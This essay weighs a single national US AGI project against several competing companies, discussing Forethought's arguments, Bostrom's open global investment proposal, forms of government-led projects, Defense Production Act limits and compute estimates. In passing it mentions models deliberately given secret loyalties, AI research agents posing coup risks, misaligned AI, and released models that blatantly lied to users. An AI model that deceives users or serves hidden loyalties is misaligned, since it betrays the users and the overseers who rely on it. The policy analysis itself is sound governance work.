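A merger would end the race between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems, because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

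The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The US has less need to race when its lead is bigger, so a faster American effort could reduce racing. A bigger lead would also give the US time to slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable.

Suppose America would reach AGI in 18 months and China in 24. If a merger pools enough compute to save four months, America's lead grows from six months to ten, and it can spend the extra time on testing. But if the merger alarms China into a crash programme that saves six months, China arrives in 18 months and the lead shrinks to four. America then has less time to pause than it would have had without the merger, and both countries reach AGI sooner.

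The merger might not save four months either. Forethought says bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow a single project, and suggests that China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. The merged project in AI 2027 has this problem and does not pause, despite its larger lead.

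In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one commenter offered nuclear fusion as a warning. Many teams were working on fusion in the 1960s, but supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, then won most of the government funding for about half a century by arguing for ever larger machines. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that the field probably centralised because the problem was hard. I think the comparison is useful mainly for showing that the AI case depends on whether researchers still need new ideas to build AGI. If they just need more chips, a merger should speed them up, but closing all but one of the laboratories would probably make new ideas harder to find.

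### Concentration of power

A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and it would have no American rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies would, because they would have to share the president's attention.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect that people outside a single national project would have less access to advanced AI, because a monopolist wouldn't face the competition that makes companies sell good models soon and at low prices. A commenter objected that a monopolist would still want to sell, since it could charge far more than its costs. One of the authors replied that it could make that money from its weaker models and keep the best ones to extend its advantage.

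They are most worried about a coup. A few people could give an AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards their own interests, and outsiders would be less likely to find these if nobody else had the skills to look. But they concede in a footnote that competition could also make it easier to build in secret loyalties, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping checks.

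Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government. The company's government starts with far more military force, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. No one else in the country has that kind of power over a project the government runs. This is a good argument, but it requires the government to notice in time that a company is becoming too powerful, which is harder while the company's best models are unreleased.

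A single project could have its own checks on power. Hadshar and Davidson consider these less robust than competition because they would be policies, which the project or the government could reverse. They had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

### The attack-surface argument

An attack surface is everything a spy could use to get in, such as employees, buildings, computers and software. Merging several companies would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. The merged project could also spend more on security than any one company, and would probably get the government's best protection.

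But some of the attack surface depends on total size. One author gave the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each. If the government merges them and spends heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 employees, any of whom could be a spy. It might also attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly warns that putting the technology in one place creates a tempting target and a single point of failure.

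One commenter didn't believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because a thief can choose the weakest. Another illustrated this with made-up numbers, in which China has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To bring the overall risk back down to 50%, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 21%.

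The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the companies might use the same software or chips. If thieves could steal from either all three companies or none, the combined risk would be only 33%. The calculation also assumes all three companies have equally good models. A worse model is less worth stealing, but the company that owns it also does less to balance the leader's power. The competition that Hadshar and Davidson want therefore makes the theft problem worse.

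One of the authors replied that several companies don't have to be as secure as one project, only secure enough. If government protection cut the risk to 2% per company, the total for three would be about 6%, which might be tolerable. The author expected the government to be able to provide SL4 security, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. SL4 and SL5 are the top two levels of a five-level scale for protecting model weights. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should stop even their top-priority ones. The author asked why the government could protect only one project this well, and the commenter's points about weak links and leaks don't establish such a limit. But the author's estimate is also a guess, and Forethought admits that its researchers aren't security experts.

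A further objection was that the note compares projects on the same date, when the merged one might have a better model. If the models were equally capable, they should be equally worth stealing, and the merged project should be better protected. The reply was that the merger itself would increase China's motivation to steal the model, because it would show that the US government considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. The conclusion was that a merger was more likely to keep the technology from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

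### How sure they are

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They think it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. They think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. Both need a competent government, either to run one project or to regulate several.

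Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain the companies, it might be possible to secure only a single project, or China might be unable to speed up as much as America. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Someone who thinks it is 50% should worry more about careless companies and less about who would control an aligned AI.

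This point drew the longest argument in the comments. One commenter compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, three projects together have a 14% chance of producing at least one, and six have a 26% chance. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, so one bad AI could do more harm than several good ones could prevent.

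Davidson replied that one good project could also save the rest by finding and sharing a way to align AI, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous, or showing that a company can be careful and still compete. Davidson would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

If five projects each had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%, and the chance that at least one failed would be 99%. Five projects would therefore very likely produce both a good AI and a bad one, so the case for keeping several developers depends on which AI would prevail. Davidson expected the good one to have a large advantage for the next few years, but thought the advantage could shift to the bad one once AI could design weapons of mass destruction.

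The commenter doubted that companies would share a solution with their competitors, and had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. In 2025 the commenter added that companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but thought a government project would not be much better by default. Davidson had also become more worried about racing because of other conversations, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

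This is a much weaker case for competition than the one in the original note. Roughly three American companies are in the lead today, and Davidson did not say where three projects would fall.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that regulated companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world own shares in them. He thinks a government could adopt this model quickly and with little public money because the present system is already a rough version of it. He offers it as an option to compare with others and says he doesn't have very high conviction in it.

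Bostrom wants private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments to buy shares in an AGI company. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Shareholders have a reason to protect a company, so he hopes widespread ownership would discourage the US government from seizing it and other countries from sabotaging it. He doesn't expect China to give up its own AGI projects in return for shares, though it might pursue them a little less urgently.

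Investors would need protection against the government taking the company or its profits. Officials could pledge not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes, preferably in laws and treaties. The company could put some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Bostrom even suggests giving foreign governments cryptographic keys to American data centres. For example, nine countries might each send a regular signal, and the data centres would shut down if six or more of them stopped.

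The companies would also have stronger governance, with more frequent board meetings and more resources for internal oversight. They could become public benefit corporations, whose directors may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. This is the weakest part of the proposal, since more meetings would probably not have helped OpenAI's board when it tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

Finally, the government would set a safety framework. It could block dangerous products, vet technical staff and stop a company from developing better models until it met the government's standards. Bostrom agrees with Aschenbrenner that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company or a standing oversight board. With such close oversight, the arrangement could become soft nationalisation,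 and would then differ from Aschenbrenner's plan mainly in who owns the AI.

Some of these parts conflict. Weights stored in several countries are harder for the US government to seize but probably easier for spies to steal, and the Pentagon is unlikely to depend on an AI that six foreign governments can switch off. Bostrom also wants the government to give up the option of taking over a private company, or at least make it very difficult, which conflicts with Forethought's argument that this option makes a private company safer.

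Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If one is better, he says, the government could license only one company or help it buy its competitors. His argument therefore defends private ownership, and supports keeping several developers only when combined with an argument like Hadshar and Davidson's.

### The inequality comparison

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to respond to the common assumption that a public project would share the benefits of AGI more fairly than a company would. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. It equals 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing the share of the total owned by each fraction of the world's population, starting from the poorest.

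Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the Gini coefficient would be one minus that fraction, or about 0.96. For world stock ownership, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Nobody has measured this precisely, so he starts from the figure for all wealth, 0.889, and adjusts it upwards because rich people own a larger share of stocks than of other wealth. By this measure, stock ownership is slightly less unequal than the benefits of a US-only project would be.

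The comparison favors the national project by assuming that every American would get an equal share and by leaving out taxes on the companies' profits, which governments could spend on people who own no shares. But it also leaves out much that would strengthen the case for the national project.

A measure of inequality that put more weight on the largest holdings could reverse Bostrom's result. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they held equal stakes in a US-only project, the 1% of people in the world with the largest stakes would own about 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably an even larger share of its stocks. The national project would therefore give less to the top 1% than the stock market does, even though it excludes more people.

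The figure is also for stocks in general, whereas founders, employees and early investors own much of the leading AI companies. New investors have to pay prices that already reflect high hopes for AGI. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the danger. He objected to a plan that would reward the people who had invested. When he wrote, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, about an eighth of what it now hopes for in its public offering. Bostrom replied that those investors had followed the existing rules, and that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily as long as the rates stayed well below 100%.

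A company can also distribute its profits widely while a few shareholders control it. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed. If one share in every hundred had 1,000 votes and the rest had one, the owners of 1% of the company would cast 91% of the votes. Even when shares have equal votes, most small investors leave voting decisions to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

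### Can the companies say no?

Supporters of a national project can answer Bostrom that an American with no savings can still vote, but without shares has no say in a company that might endanger everyone. Bostrom replies that 95.8% of the world has no vote in America either, and that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor. That helps foreigners somewhat, but a company's owners could still gain from taking a risk that falls mostly on other people.

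Another commenter worried that a company's leaders could shape its AI to benefit themselves at the expense of the public and other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too. He also thinks his model has a safety advantage because it provides a "dual veto", meaning that either the company or the government can stop a dangerous AI, whereas in a Manhattan Project only the government can.

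The dual veto works best with one company. If there are five and one refuses to build something dangerous, the other four can still build it, so only the government's veto can stop the technology. Bostrom himself acknowledges that if one company gives up a harmful but profitable product, another may simply supply it instead. He also accepts that a leading developer with close competitors has less room to pause for safety. Government permission for large training runs therefore matters more when there are several companies, and the power to grant or refuse it is one of the two that define a government-led project.

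### Would the government keep its promise?

Bostrom's model also depends on investors believing that the government won't take the company once it succeeds. He argues that American property law is more reliable than American treaties. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements that included a promise to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology that British scientists had helped to develop. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. When the government takes property, however, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it.

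He acknowledges exceptions. During the Depression, the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court sided with the government by five votes to four in 1935. Many Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War. The government can also freeze foreigners' assets in a national security crisis, and AGI would give it an obvious reason to declare one.

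The larger problem is that the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property as long as it pays. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, despite a treaty that guaranteed them the land. Bostrom cites this as a broken treaty, but it also tests the Fifth Amendment protection he relies on, because the Sioux won compensation under it. The Supreme Court upheld their award in 1980. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion, because they want the land back. Investors who want only a profit might accept a fair price for their shares in an AGI company, but a foreign government that had bought shares to have a say in how AGI develops would, like the Sioux, be offered money in place of what it wanted.

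## Forms a government-led project could take

The government could lead an AGI project without taking over any company, though investors in Bostrom's model would fear a takeover. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the write-up of a forecasting workshop, divides government-led projects into five forms. In all five, the government controls training and the finished model, though a company may still choose the data, run the training day to day and keep its own copy of the model. The forms differ in who owns the laboratory and whether the owner had a choice about taking part.

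### The five forms

A government laboratory does the whole project itself. Either an agency owns most of the laboratory or officials make up most of its management. The Navy owns and runs the Naval Research Laboratory, which built America's first working radar in the 1930s. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a private partner operates it. Who operates a laboratory affects hiring, because ordinary federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000 and a private operator can pay more.

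The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, has argued that the government should build AI in-house, partly because staff who believe in the mission would cost less. Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputing, calls this "patently absurd" and points out that the Energy Department relies heavily on contractors for the machines it already has. Vanderbilt's better argument is that an agency with its own experts can judge what contractors are selling. That justifies hiring some good researchers, but a laboratory that has to overtake OpenAI needs hundreds.

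The government could contract with one company to build the system in that company's own laboratory. Lockheed built the U-2 spy plane for the CIA this way, and it first flew in August 1955, about eight months after the government approved the project. Work can start quickly because the team already exists, but the government has to choose one company while several are close to the lead.

A consortium brings two or more laboratories into one project, whoever owns them. The workshop's organisers count both the Manhattan Project and ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that preceded the internet, as examples. The category also includes Aschenbrenner's merger and a looser arrangement in which companies stay separate and divide up the work. A consortium means the government doesn't have to choose a single laboratory, but it requires rivals to share their methods with each other.

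In the workshop's definition, a nationalised project begins in a private laboratory and moves to a government one partway through. The government might take the whole company, the research team or just the partly trained weights. If it takes the company before the training run begins, the result is a government laboratory. If it waits until the model is finished, the government has acquired AGI but hasn't led the project that built it. None of the 35 American innovations that the organisers collected came about through nationalisation. The Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations in April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, and kept control until 1920. But those stations already worked, so the Navy didn't have to finish developing the technology.

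Legal compulsion means using a law to make a company do the work in its own laboratory. If officials only threaten compulsion and the company signs a contract, the company counts as a contractor. In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them, so the order is weak evidence of what would happen if a company objected to the work.

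The workshop's participants thought a consortium was the most likely of the five forms and compulsion the least likely. The table compares these forms and also includes soft nationalisation, which stops short of a government-led project.

| Form | Who starts and stops training | Who holds the weights | Who employs the researchers | How it is funded | How fast it can begin | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
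| Government laboratory | The agency in charge | The government | The government or a private operator | Money from Congress | Slowly, probably years | Agency head, to the president and Congress |
| Private contractor | The agency, under the contract | The government, and perhaps the company | The company | Money from Congress, perhaps with the company's own | Months, once there is money | The agency for decisions, the company for the work |
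| Consortium | A joint programme office | The government, and perhaps some members | Mostly the member companies | Members, Congress or both | Months for a loose one, longer for a merger | Programme director, with blame spread among members |
| Nationalised company | New government managers | The government | The government, if staff stay | Compensation plus running costs, from Congress | Quickly on paper, then lawsuits | Agency head, to the president and Congress |
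| Compelled company | The agency, by legal order | The government and the company | The company | The contract price, from Congress | Days to issue an order, then lawsuits | The agency for the order, the company for the work |
| Soft nationalisation | The company, within government limits | The company | The company | The company's investors and customers | Already under way | The company's board, with several regulators |

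The contractor and the loose consortium can start soonest without resistance, because the researchers keep their employers. But the government then depends on people it can't easily replace. A government laboratory has the clearest chain of command but is the least likely to catch up. Any form that let companies keep a copy of the weights would also cause problems. For example, a contractor that had built AGI for the Pentagon would want to sell it, and the contract would have to settle in advance whether it could.

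### A three-month delay in each form

Aschenbrenner's example of a hard decision is whether to delay the next training run by three months, as some developers want, after ambiguous safety tests. In all five forms an official makes the final decision, so the forms differ mainly in who can resist it and who pays for the project.

At a government laboratory, the director would take the question to the head of the department and perhaps to the president. Staff could object up the chain of command and Congress could hold hearings, but nobody outside the executive branch could stop the run without a new law. Taxpayers would pay for the delay. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the cost of a project on the Manhattan Project's scale at about $122 billion a year, or $30 billion for three months. Some of that spending would still be useful, since the chips could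 run safety experiments during the delay.

If a contractor were doing the work, the agency could order it to stop. A long-standing clause in federal contracts lets the government suspend work for 90 days, almost exactly the delay in question, and requires it to pay the contractor's resulting costs. The contractor would have less power if it wanted the delay and the agency didn't. It could argue its case or break the contract, but breaking the contract would be a serious threat only if no rival could finish the job.

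Members of a consortium would probably disagree. A company whose design was not chosen might want three months to improve it, while the company whose model was next in line would say the test results were good enough. The programme director would hear better technical arguments than from a single contractor, but also more self-interested ones. The members would also want payment for the staff and chips they had lent.

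A nationalised company would have the same chain of command as a government laboratory, but its researchers would have originally joined a private company. They could resign in protest if they thought a training run was reckless or a delay was pointless, and enough resignations would delay the project whatever officials had decided. The former shareholders would already have been compensated, so they would lose nothing from the delay.

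Compulsion is most awkward when the company wants to wait and the government orders it to carry on. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, expects a company in that position to comply under protest, because disobeying can be a crime, and to ask a court to block the order within days. The judge would then decide whether the order was legal, not whether the model was safe.

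Under soft nationalisation, the company would decide for itself whether to delay a training run, unless the run needed a permit. Its shareholders would bear the cost of a delay, and it could also lose customers to rivals unless a permit system delayed them too.

Any of the five forms could include a check on the official in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give an expert board the legal power to refuse the next training run.

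### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, described soft nationalisation in 2024. They expect the government to use one policy lever after another as its security worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort, rather than suddenly replacing the AI industry with one big Project. They list thirteen kinds of lever, each with mild and drastic versions.

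| Lever | Mild version | Drastic version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular data on operations | Officials stationed inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or appointment of executives |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | AI teams merged into a federal agency |
| Development | Reporting of large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
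| Uses | Reports of misuse | Licences for some uses and bans on others |
| Compute | Reporting of chips and data centres | Government ownership of large data centres |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of key researchers |
| Research | Classification of some findings | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reporting of break-ins | Mandatory defences, tested by government hackers |
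| Containment | Isolated environments for testing | An off switch in a federal agency's hands |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

A reader objected that the mild versions are ordinary regulation, which nearly every industry has, and one of the authors agreed that the term doesn't fit every lever. At the other end, a few levers together can amount to a government-led project. For example, one law might let the White House halt any large training run, and another might entitle the government to a copy of any militarily important model. *The US Government's Role* points out that neither power alone would be enough, but the two together could be. The government might therefore end up leading an AGI project without anyone having proposed one to Congress.

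On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its best models, Mythos and Fable. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law and says it raised doubts about whether the government may dictate who uses an AI system. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. While in force, the order kept the models from many people who wanted to use them, but the government didn't acquire the models or gain any say over what Anthropic trained next.

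The government has also been buying shares, and owns stakes in Intel and in mining and quantum computing companies, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports. OpenAI has floated giving the government 5% of the company, which would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the top AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

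A 5% stake in an AI company wouldn't let the government stop a training run, but it would give the government a reason not to want one stopped. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A small stake could therefore weaken oversight while appearing to strengthen it. The Senate's defence panel had a related worry about the Pentagon's investments in private companies. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) describes the panel's plan for an oversight board and limits on such stakes.

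Even a majority stake wouldn't guarantee government control of an AI company, though it would make the company a government laboratory by the workshop's definition. The Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy but mostly left the managers to run it.

### Partial centralisation

A government could also centralise one stage of AI development and leave the rest to competition. One project would do all the large pretraining runs and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could train models further only as needed for that work, including to make AI agents that help with its research. It could not sell anything. More than five companies would adapt its models, build products on them and compete for customers. Electricity works roughly like this in some places, where the company that owns the transmission lines is not allowed to sell power to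 households.

This is full centralisation by Hadshar and Davidson's definition, since only one Western project does pretraining. But it addresses their concern that a monopolist could charge high prices and keep its best models to itself. The project would have no profits to spend on lobbying and no Western rival to race. A three-month delay would also affect every company equally, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor.

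A ban on selling products would not address the risk from the project's research agents, because an intelligence explosion would happen inside the project. Whoever commands those agents could pose a coup risk even if the project earned no revenue.

The line between the stages is also hard to enforce. Companies improve models a great deal after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. If a company put enough compute into this, it could make the next dangerous advance without doing a pretraining run, so the rule would need to limit later training too. The companies would also need access to the weights. Sending copies to six companies would give spies six more places to steal them from, while keeping the weights in the project's own data centres would make every company depend on the project to stay in business.

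Partial centralisation doesn't have to be government-led, since a regulated private monopoly could do the same job.

### What the law allows

A president who wanted to act quickly would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act. In *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Phillips (2026) reports that Trump has said existing laws are enough to rein in AI, but that experts warn nobody has tested them on frontier models.

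The act came closest to being tested in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it unless Anthropic gave up contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, so no court ruled on the act. The administration instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government.

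Rozenshtein's analysis of the dispute shows how far the act might reach. The government's power to have its orders filled first is well established. The act's text gives it much broader powers to force a company to accept a contract and to allocate goods and services, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The hard question is whether the government is asking for something the company already makes, because the act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Claude without the contractual limits is arguably the same product on different terms, so the government had a decent case for demanding it. Its case would be weaker for a Claude retrained to remove its safety limits, which looks more like a new product.

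By that reasoning, an order to build AGI would be hard to defend in court, since no company sells it. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, and a company might also argue that training a model is a form of speech. An order that only gave a willing company priority access to chips for a training run would be much easier to defend.

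Hastings-Woodhouse describes a less direct route, in which the government could use the allocation power to direct so much compute to its own project that other companies would still exist but couldn't train a leading model. Whether the act allows this is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could control the civilian market in chips only after finding that they were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military couldn't otherwise get enough without serious disruption.

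A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. It would also confine the act's priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, so members of both parties want to narrow the act. The full 18 months might still be long enough for an intelligence explosion.

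The act also keeps expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending bill. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that when the act lapsed in 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it.

Money is a firmer limit, because the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap funding bill became law in early September and funds the government until 11 December. Until then, the Pentagon can't use the money to start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. Only Congress, not the president, could make an exception, and it could do so in a day.

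The Defense Production Act has its own fund, but it is far too small for a national AGI project. The fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money a year, and Congress must pass a law to allow purchases or subsidies totalling more than $50 million to fix an industrial shortage. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for the act's programmes in 2027, but more than half of that was for chemicals, minerals and munitions. A consortium might avoid this funding problem if its members covered their own costs, which is one reason the workshop's participants gave for expecting a consortium.

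The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation if it took over an AI company. Courts usually measure this by fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid the owner. OpenAI's last valuation and the valuation Anthropic hopes for in its public offering add up to about $2.25 trillion, more than twice the $1.07 trillion for all of 2027 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Taking only the model weights might not cost much less, because they account for a large part of the companies' value and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

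The leading case on seizing an industry is from 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no such power, because no law gave it to him and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The Defense Production Act allowed some requisitions at the time, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

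In the opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who nationalised an AI company today would be close to the weak end, since Congress later let those requisition powers lapse. One older law, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a defence order. Nobody has tried it on an AI laboratory. It applies to goods that Congress has approved buying for military use, so the president would still need Congress's approval.

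The steel case may protect AI companies less than it seems to. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks before the final ruling, which would be a long time in an intelligence explosion. Seizing an AI company would also be harder to reverse than seizing the mills. If officials had copied the company's weights before the ruling, a judge could order them to delete the copies but would have trouble verifying that they had.

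### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calculated how much compute a national project could gather by the end of 2027 if politics were no obstacle. They assumed it would spend about $244 billion a year for three years. That is about 0.8% of current US gross domestic product, the same share the Apollo programme took at its peak and twice the Manhattan Project's.

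Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. The chips could then perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. They would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run if they ran at 40% of their capacity and used a low-precision format that doubles their speed. A separate projection from Nvidia's sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

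The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought this manageable, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also suggested requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. The Defense Production Act no longer allows this, but its priority orders might work almost as well. In 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to make gas suppliers keep delivering to a nearly bankrupt California utility.

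Pooling the companies' existing chips would by itself give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest private project and bring progress forward by about a year. So roughly half of the gain comes from the merger and doesn't depend on the extra money.

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for a national project, would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers need time for smaller trial runs before a huge one, and a buyer this large would push up prices. The date has also slipped because no such project has begun. Three years of spending from 2027 would last until about the end of 2029, unless the government took over chips that companies had already bought.

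Private spending has since overtaken these figures. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Some of that is for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, but the total of about $500 billion is, as a share of the economy, four times the Manhattan Project and twice Apollo. A government that spent $122 billion on its own chips would be a smaller customer than Amazon and would have to wait for the same factories to make them. To be much bigger than the largest company's effort, a national project would have to use the companies' chips, which would require the companies to agree or Congress to pay.

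## Is a government takeover likely?

Aschenbrenner thinks the government is certain to end up in charge. One heading in *Situational Awareness* reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He wrote that in June 2024, and we can now compare it with two and a half years of events and one careful attempt to estimate the probability.

### Why a single project is not inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson, who oppose merging the American companies, reply to the claim in an appendix to their Forethought note. They agree that if a merger were certain, people should start working on a good version now. If the claim is false, it can therefore do harm, because people who believe it may help plan a project they would otherwise oppose.

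They had heard the argument that training will become too expensive for more than one project. They reply that rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to train and customers will pay $250 billion for it. Two companies that split the market equally would each take in $125 billion and make a profit. With a third, each would take in only about $83 billion and lose money, so the market would support two. Competition might also produce enough new ideas to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

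The companies' finances fit this reply fairly well so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter in mid-2026, while OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for the year. At least two companies can still pay for leading models, though OpenAI relies on investors to do so.

Another argument is that the first company to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that no other company matters. Hadshar and Davidson are very worried about this but think the government could prevent it. The government could put outside overseers in the company, require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms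 as well as more chips. Aschenbrenner's estimates, as Dubach summarises them, imply that it grows about tenfold a year, so the rule on selling weights would keep rivals about a year behind. But a government able to impose all this during an intelligence explosion would already have much of the control over the company that a national project would give it.

The argument closest to Aschenbrenner's is that AGI matters too much to national security for the government to stay out of it. Hadshar and Davidson also expect heavy government involvement, but they point out that it could take the form of defence contracts and partnerships. The Pentagon, for example, buys fighter jets from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin without merging the two companies. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI companies must merge, but a weaker one to the claim that the government will take charge, since a government-led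 project could use one company and leave the others alone.

### A forecast of 34%

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* in 2025. It is based on a three-hour online workshop that Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney ran with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

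The participants had to assume that someone in the United States would develop the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. They then estimated the chance that the developer would be a government-led project with control of both the training and the finished model.

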